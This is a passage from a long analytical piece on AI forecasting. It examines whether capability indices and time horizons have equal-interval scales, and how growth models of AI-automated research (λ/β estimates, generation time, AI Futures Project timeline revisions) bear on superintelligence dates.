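In the earlier invented example, Model A's capability of 2 becomes 7.4 and the medium test's difficulty of 3 becomes 20.1. The predicted score is still 7.4 / (7.4 + 20.1) = 27 per cent, and the other predictions don't change either. But the three models' capabilities change from 2, 4 and 5 to 7.4, 54.6 and 148, so the gap between the second and third models goes from half the gap between the first and second to twice it. A company whose models gained one unit of capability a year on the old scale would multiply their capability by 2.7 every year on the new one.

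Specialists in educational testing have known about this problem since at least 1975. Ballou quotes one of them, Mislevy, who wrote in 1987 that a good fit "is not sufficient grounds to claim scale properties stronger than ordinal".

The index also assumes that every benchmark has the same S-curve, apart from position and steepness. Lewis sees no good reason why benchmarks on such different subjects should all behave this way. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would show only how the models rank, and any transformation of the capability scale that kept this ranking would fit the scores equally well.

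### Benchmarks built around the models they test

Lewis's last premise is that benchmark writers design their benchmarks to separate current models. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark is best at telling models apart when their ability is close to the difficulty of its questions, so new models lead people to write new benchmarks. Switching benchmarks can then make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

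Lewis thinks a change in the benchmarks may explain the apparent acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the tasks those models do best. The new benchmarks may have shifted what the index counts as general ability towards reasoning and so exaggerated the models' gains. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

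He suspects a similar effect in METR's time horizons, which combine a suite of very short tasks with suites of longer ones. The trend bends upwards at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. After that, long tasks decide the score, and the same improvement can look much larger. If a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its score on one-step tasks rises by five points, but its chance of completing a task with 20 such steps rises from 12 to 36 per cent.

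Fitting one curve to both kinds of task can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, the estimate fell by about a quarter.

Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because they were too easy for most of the models tested on them. He did not recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, because he thought the results would be too noisy to settle the matter.

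WeirdML is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. That fits his explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Epoch AI's explanation is that companies have not concentrated their recent training on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

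The timing at different companies counts against Lewis. If new benchmarks had caused the bend, every company's trend should bend at about the same level of capability. OpenAI's trend bent in late 2024, when its best models scored about 136. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score was already 141.8 in February 2025, but it rose only to 144.4 by August, which is still the old pace of about 6 points a year. The scores are uncertain by a point or two, so this is not decisive. Lewis could reply that Anthropic was slower to adopt the kind of training that raises scores on the new benchmarks. But in that case each company did make a real change to its training, and the open question is how much that change helps on other work.

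### One upgrade measured three ways

METR's figures for two successive Claude models are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. (METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, which presumably explains the difference.)

In minutes, the upgrade added 426, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In doublings it added log₂(719 / 293) = 1.3, compared with about 8 doublings between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Starting from GPT-4 lets us compare the same upgrade on Epoch AI's index:

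| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Upgrade as a share of the earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 290 | 426 | 147% |
| Doublings of the horizon | 6.4 | 1.3 | 20% |
| Points on the index | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |

If minutes measure capability and the horizon keeps doubling, each doubling must add as much as all the progress before it. A single upgrade could then add more than all earlier upgrades combined, which Lewis finds absurd.

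He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder. A steady gain in ability would then keep doubling the horizon. Consistent with this, each additional 6 per cent of METR's tasks that models complete corresponds to roughly one doubling. The gap between METR's own staff and its contractors also fits, since the staff finished repairs 5 to 18 times as fast but few people would call them that many times as capable.

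Hours may still be a useful unit. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do jobs twice as long might be worth twice as much. The horizon would then measure economic usefulness, though Lewis doubts that the two are closely linked.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether mental abilities are quantities. Michell's *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) divides measurement into two tasks, showing that an attribute comes in amounts and finding a way to estimate those amounts. His *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) argues that psychologists have never seriously tested whether mental attributes are quantities.

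*Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) extends the criticism to the family of formulas that Epoch AI's index uses. Strangely, a test without random error would lose its equal steps. People would answer correctly whenever their ability was at least equal to the question's difficulty, so their answers would reveal only an order. In a real test, all the information about distances comes from how often people miss easy questions or get hard ones right, and the statistician has assumed the shape of that pattern.

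*Why psychometrics is not pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) replies that these formulas include probabilities to deal with measurement error, which is ordinary scientific practice. This is a fair defence of using probabilities, but it does not show that the assumed curve is correct.

Data can provide some evidence about whether steps are equal. If replacing one question with a harder one exactly cancels out pupil B's advantage over pupil A, and the same swap exactly cancels out pupil C's advantage over pupil B, then the two advantages are equal in a sense that doesn't depend on the curve. Ballou explains that if such comparisons agree whichever questions we use, the scale has equal intervals, so being able to transform it does not by itself make it ordinal. But he thinks real test data are very unlikely to meet the conditions exactly, and each pupil answers too few questions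 to reveal most violations. The AI index has even less data, with about 40 benchmarks and many missing scores.

The same ability may have a second interval scale. Ballou imagines a factory that rates its workers using each worker's output on each machine. An engineer with a stopwatch rates them by the share of time they spend working. Both scales have equal steps, but one is the logarithm of the other, so the larger of two gaps on one scale can be the smaller on the other. The managers have to decide which scale measures what they care about. The relationship between index points and hours of work is also roughly logarithmic.

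Schools face a similar problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale. On one American scale, average reading scores rose by 14.7 points between the second and third grades but only 1.9 between the eighth and ninth. Older children may learn more slowly, or a point may represent more learning in the later grades.

Ballou asked 108 staff and students in his department to compare two pupils who each improved from two correct answers to seven. One pupil's questions covered simple addition and subtraction, and the other's included fractions and algebra. According to the scale, the two had to learn the same amount. Only 15 people agreed, while 47 thought the pupil with the harder questions had to learn more. (Another 13 chose the pupil with the easier questions, and 33 said the answer was indeterminate.)

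He then bent the scale of mathematics scores from nearly 100,000 pupils slightly, so that the typical pupil gained the same amount every year. On the original scale, high scorers and low scorers gained about equally between the second and third grades. On the bent scale, high scorers gained nearly eight times as much as low scorers, even though the pupils' answers were the same.

Measured growth also depends on which questions connect the tests. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* found that children's progress in mathematics looks much larger when these questions come from the higher grade. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009) made eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests and found that the amount of growth varied with the method, but growth slowed with age on all eight.

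### How far the index can be defended

Epoch AI says its index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but that other things we care about need not rise in proportion to the index. This is a sensible way to define the units, but people's impressions of progress don't always match the index. Lewis points out that in Ho and colleagues' original version, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues thought their sparse data on early models might partly explain this.

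The index does not depend heavily on the exact curve, since a cut-off straight line fits the scores equally well. Lewis accepts that most reasonable curves would preserve the broad trend, and he expects the acceleration would still appear with a different curve. His more serious objection is to using one shape for every benchmark, which comparing the straight line with the original curve doesn't test.

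Another defence is that separate measures agree. The index, the time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests all showed faster progress after reasoning models appeared. This is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because similar tests may have distorted all three. The comparison also depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon because it grows in a roughly straight line. Measured in minutes, the horizon would have grown faster every year even without a change of pace in 2024.

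Different sets of benchmarks can also give different results for the same model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and other practical tasks. The estimates differ on whether progress had sped up at all, which matters more to a forecaster than a difference in units.

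The best reply is that a forecast needs only a trend that continues and a score that reliably marks the milestone, not equal steps of capability. Forecasters can test whether the trend continues by hiding the most recent results and checking which curve predicts them best, as Epoch AI did when it looked for an acceleration. Lewis calls extrapolating to a threshold "fine in itself", but warns that the forecast then depends entirely on whether the threshold means what the forecaster says it does.

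### Which forecasts depend on equal steps

This objection doesn't apply to rankings, which need only an order. It also doesn't apply to forecasts of an observable feat, as long as the forecaster puts the trend and the threshold on the same scale. For example, the forecast date for a month-long horizon is September 2027 whether we treat the trend as exponential growth in hours or as a straight line in doublings.

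The objection matters more when a forecaster draws a straight line without a good reason for the choice of scale. Suppose we know only that the horizon is 27 hours and was half that 3.6 months earlier. A straight line in doublings reaches a working month (167 hours) in September 2027, but a straight line in hours reaches it only at the end of 2029. Six years of METR's results fit the line in doublings better. A new benchmark, or one whose tests have changed, may have no such record.

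Equal steps would not guarantee that a trend continues, either. Money has equal units and a true zero, but a reader of Lewis's post calculated that if current trends continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Claims about the pace of progress are the most vulnerable to unequal step sizes. "Progress doubled in 2024" could be true of index points without being true of whatever we mean by capability. Such a claim is more credible if it holds on several reasonable scales and for a fixed set of benchmarks.

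Thresholds based on the size of a gap also depend on the choice of scale. The AI Futures Project's rule, applied earlier to the gap between domain experts and top performers, placed superintelligence at 8.51, which AI would reach in about 2036. If we replace each capability C with *e^C* and apply the same rule, the threshold converts back to 5.53 on the original scale. At the same yearly gain, AI would reach it in about mid-2030. Both calculations use the same test scores and trend, but their dates are more than five years apart.

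## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The trends in the earlier sections describe progress that people made using machines as tools. Forecasters can often predict when AGI will arrive by extending such a trend, because human researchers will do most of the work until then. Superintelligence is further off, and at some point before it, AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves. The pace will then depend on how many of them there are and how good they are. A forecaster who simply extends the trend to superintelligence is in effect assuming that a company with millions of automated researchers would advance no faster than one with a few thousand human ones.

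Forecasts of superintelligence therefore need a model of feedback, a rule for how much faster AI improves as AI gets better.

### Good's argument and Solomonoff's calculation

In 1965, Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. That is too strong, because his argument doesn't cover how much better each machine is than the last, or how long it takes to build. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Good asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the ultraintelligent machines that would design later ones, and he did not try to estimate the size or speed of the improvements.

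Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did supply numbers. A pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, he assumed that AI researchers would make computers cheaper and that cheaper computers would allow more AI researchers:

*dc/dt = R × x*

*d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c*

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community with machines. The second equation gives the growth rate of x. The price of computing halves every four years when c is 1, as Solomonoff thought it did in 1985, and every two years when c is 2.

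He guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million by 2025. If somebody then spent $10 million a year on them (R = 0.1), c would become infinite after about 11 years, in 2036. The wait would be 4.6 years with ten times that spending and 21.5 years with a tenth of it.

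Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Solomonoff claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, enough to produce a century's worth of inventions in a single year. He did not expect anything to become infinite, and he noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer apply.

His forecast of hardware prices was too cautious. It implied that computing power equal to a brain's would cost $10,000 in 2025, but by Moravec's estimate of the brain, a graphics card costing $1,000 to $2,000 had reached that level a few years earlier. His timeline, however, starts only when software can do a computer scientist's job. He thought this required a general theory of problem solving, for which he allowed 1 to 50 years.

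### The growth equation

Recent models put the feedback mainly in software. Chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can put a better program to work almost at once. The usual starting point is an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

A is the level of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ describes what extra effort adds. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and if λ is below 1, it less than doubles it because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer:

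*growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β*

The better the software already is, the more effort it takes to improve it by another 1 per cent. As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives:

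*growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)*

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress is faster than exponential. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers the growth rate.

Take β = 1 and k = 1, and let A start at 1. With λ = 1.2, the first doubling takes (1 − 2^(−0.2)) / 0.2 = 0.65 units of time, and each later one takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last:

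| λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 3.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 2.59 | 15 |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 units of time. But the software becomes about a thousand times better in every row, so a company could reach superintelligence without runaway growth if superintelligence is not too many doublings away.

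### Estimates of λ and β

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this equation to current AI. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day:

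*10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers*

The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

Growth keeps accelerating if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. The main estimates come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them extend below 1, so the data for those areas are also compatible with progress that slows.

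Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace of software progress, a doubling every 4.5 months, and find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. With the same β and first doubling time, the tenfold speed-up would take 31 months if λ/β were 1.2 and 9 months if it were 1.9.

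The estimate of λ is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done, whereas the economists who developed the equation assume less than twice as much. This may be partly because compute grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimated effect of adding researchers includes gains that came from compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that it would make the ratio too high. Other omissions could make the ratio too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

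It is also unclear what A should measure. The step from A to E works if A is how efficiently software runs, because the same compute can then run more AI researchers. But Ho and Whitfill measured the efficiency of training. Toby Ord (2026) also points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of labour, with more and more researchers who are no cleverer than before. That might satisfy a definition of superintelligence based on outperforming large organisations, but it would not obviously satisfy Bostrom's.

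### From the equation to a forecast

The simple equation starts from the point where AI research is fully automated. To predict when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster also has to estimate when that point will come, how much AI will help with research before then, and how far beyond that point superintelligence lies.

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over tasks gradually before full automation. As the effective compute used in the largest training run grows, AI can do a larger share of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and the model tracks that share from 20 to 100 per cent. AI also helps improve chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. This feedback is weak at first because tasks that only people can do still limit progress. Davidson set the threshold for full automation using the same kind of reasoning as Cotra's biological anchors,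 so his model shares their uncertainty.

The supplements to *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, divide the path to superintelligence into milestones, starting with a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, and ending with superintelligence itself. One supplement extrapolates time horizons to date the first milestone. Another estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides by the AI research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI improves when AI helps with the research. If people alone would need ten years for a step and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step takes about five months. This is how the scenario fits all its milestones into 2027. Nobody has data on how long people would need to go from expert-level AI to superintelligence, so the estimate for human researchers alone is a guess.

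The AI Futures Project merged the two calculations into one model in December 2025. It has three stages:

| Stage | What AI takes over | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing code | Automated Coder: the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| 2 | Deciding what to research | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones working without AI |
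| 3 | Improving further on its own research | Superintelligence |

The model uses effective compute as its scale throughout. In the second stage, the most important quantity is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI writes code quickly and cheaply, progress is limited mainly by the chips available for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

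In the model's version of the comparison between λ and β, better taste alone produces runaway growth if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. This happened in 38 per cent of simulations with the settings that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose. Many of the others still reached superintelligence fairly quickly, and the median simulation took five years to get there from an Automated Coder.

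### Three ways to set the threshold for an Automated Coder

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version based this estimate on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found the result extremely sensitive to one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggested estimating how much AI speeds up research instead.

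Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede both that people disagree strongly about this number and that nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two alternatives in August, and they prefer the one based on coding speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means no help at all, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

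*months = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))*

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
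| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Present speed-up of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the full model. Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can write code less efficiently than people do and still replace them. The choice between the two thresholds moves the date by less than four months, so this method largely avoids the problem that time horizons had. However, the speed-up itself is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. When asked in April, Anthropic's employees gave estimates that averaged 4.

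The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, these figures imply a doubling time of two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about three and a half months because Anthropic's latest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they do so by the same factor in every survey, the speed-up has still more than tripled.

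The third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. Its weakness, as described in the opening section, is that nobody knows what revenue corresponds to a given capability. All three methods give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without seeing the other results.

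### Chips, data and time

The most common objection to these models is that researchers must test their ideas by training AI models, and a company has a limited number of chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the little evidence available suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they make the experiments and the full-sized runs more efficient by the same factor. But researchers can already predict how some large models will perform from much smaller ones. If they get better at this, or if automated researchers choose their experiments better, a company will learn more from the same chips. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle whether limited chips would prevent an explosion.

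Training data may also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies now work around this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. AI research suits this method because a program can measure whether a change made training faster, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. The method could therefore make AI superhuman at AI research but leave it ordinary in many other fields, which would not meet a definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all domains.

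Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI instantly did 90 per cent of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If that means 26 per cent of working time, this automation alone would speed research up by about 35 per cent. A 2026 analysis by Davidson and three economists finds that an explosion remains possible if the automated share rises quickly enough, though the analysis relies on progress in hardware as well as software. No one knows which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will matter.

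Even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for training runs, and the largest can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity. In a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, researchers who run on computers double the computers' speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each cycle takes at least three months, only a finite number fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each cycle adds.

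Progress could still be extremely fast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed three-month delay to the growth equation and uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β. The logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months, so software that was 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better six months later and 100 million times better six months after that. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August, which made very fast transitions to superintelligence less likely.

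Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Growth would start at today's exponential rate, accelerate as machines shortened each round, settle into a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. Physical limits might stop it, but so might the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data. A forecaster who uses the growth equation to predict when superintelligence will arrive has to assume that none of these limits comes first.

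### Whether the shape of the curve decides the result

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model that *AI 2027* used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One of the model's curves made each doubling of the time horizon take 10 per cent less time than the last, as in the example given earlier. The date on which such a curve becomes infinite hardly depends on how capable AI is now. In that example, it would be 36 months away whether today's systems could handle 27-hour tasks or only one-second tasks. titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for this curve and that many others fit the same few data points.

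The forecasters had based their forecast only partly on the curve, and they soon revised the model. The AI Futures Project's December version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed AI would help less in the years leading up to it. titotal's point still applied, because changing one number that describes the shape of the horizon curve could move the date by 21 years.

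Ord makes a related criticism, that the growth equation allows only exponential growth, slower growth, or growth that leads to a singularity. Other equally simple equations allow growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. This happens, for example, if each automated researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn from one another. Suppose an index of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. The growth equation would imply an approaching singularity, but there would never be one if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

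The choice of scale matters less for a singularity than for other claims about pace. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, and both scales give the same date for the singularity. This doesn't hold for every pair of scales. A time horizon, for example, could become infinite because a system had stopped failing at the kinds of task in METR's suite, even if it could do nothing else.

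A model that fits a long record well can also fail as a forecast. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a runaway curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The feedback had been real, since more people had meant more inventions and more food, but it ended when families began to have fewer children soon after the paper appeared.

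### Human and organisational limits

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object on different grounds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they do not assume that automated research leads to superintelligence. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research.

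The point about effects is compatible with the growth equation, which describes what AI can do, not how fast hospitals or governments adopt it. Chan and colleagues themselves say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The feedback loop only requires a few AI companies to reorganise their research, which they have strong reasons to do.

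Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also make a more damaging observation, that there is a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Coding tasks mostly have checkable answers, while tasks that require research taste are mostly open-ended. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Epoch AI found that the best models tended to stick with existing ideas and their own first attempts. If research taste improves much more slowly than coding, an Automated Coder could arrive on schedule and a superhuman researcher many years later.

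Companies could also divert some of the automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculate the effect of diverting a growing share. With Chan and colleagues' values, a runaway becomes ordinary exponential growth if the diverted share is 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. Diverting a constant share only delays the runaway. The same arithmetic should apply to automated researchers who sit idle waiting for people to approve their work. The AI Futures Project's dates exclude all such delays, because the project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

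### What data could reveal in advance

The growth equation treats progress as smooth, but real improvements arrive one at a time and nobody knows when the next will come. Li and colleagues built a random version in which each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor, and improvements arrive more often as A rises. Randomness does not change the condition for a runaway, but it does spread out the dates. They also imagined an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and has to decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way:

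| Size of each improvement | Average time to singularity | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

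Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts. If progress consists of many small steps, the date is fairly predictable and an observer gets most of a year's warning. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the date could fall almost anywhere within several years, and the evidence becomes clear only when there is little time left to act on it.

Real observers would do worse, because the imaginary one knows in advance the starting pace and exactly how much each improvement would speed things up. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that not knowing the starting pace would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent. Improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. It also reported that AI agents worked 3.1 days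 for every human working day, but that figure does not measure how much research they got done.

AI companies have more useful data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring each company to report how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, because those figures are needed for better estimates of λ/β. Ord would add the generation time to these reports, especially for the main training runs.

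As the explosion got closer, the uncertainty about its timing would shrink roughly in proportion to the time left. When each improvement doubles A, the 90 per cent range for the remaining time always runs from about 2 to 7 times the current doubling time. That is roughly one to three and a half years if the doubling time is six months, and two to seven months if it is one month.

All these calculations treat the ratio λ/β as known. Li and colleagues instead used a range of ratios that matches the first of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, and found a 26 per cent chance of no runaway. If there was one, the median wait was 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average wait was infinite, because a ratio barely above 1 can delay the singularity almost indefinitely.

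## How the research speed-up forecasts have fared since 2025

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates every few months since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and its forecasters usually explain what changed their minds. Nobody can grade those dates yet because they are all still in the future, but the forecasts also had implications for 2025 and 2026. The project's model seems to have been badly wrong about how much AI would be speeding up AI research by now.

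### The scenario's year and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Most of its authors expected this to take longer. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when work began in the summer of 2024, but had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because rewriting the scenario would have been annoying. The other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The post suggests treating the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of possible outcomes would be slower.

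The most likely year for an event can easily come before the median year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 18 per cent to 2028, 15 per cent to 2029 and the remaining 37 per cent to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 per cent, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

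The model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Eli Lifland, who used the model, gave a later median of 2030 because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
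| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | about the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestones changed. An Automated Coder is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder milestone of 2025. SAR, an AI workforce that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, is a higher bar.

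### Later, then sooner

The rebuilt model of December 2025 moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, but Lifland's own median moved by only about two years because he had already allowed for some of the error.

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again, for two main reasons. First, METR's revised task suite and newly tested models suggested that time horizons were doubling faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

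A simple calculation separates the two changes. Assume an 80 per cent horizon of one hour that doubles at a steady rate, with 2,000 hours in a working year:

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months |

The faster doubling shortens the forecast by 19 months and the lower requirement by 6, though Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half. So most of the revision came from the trend, and the rest from his impression of one model. But as an earlier section explained, part of the trend's steepening came from METR's change of tasks rather than from a change in the models.

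The forecasters also cited AI companies' revenue growth and the predictions of some company researchers they respect, who still expected research to be automated even sooner than the forecasters did. They gave these predictions little weight because many other researchers expect automation later.

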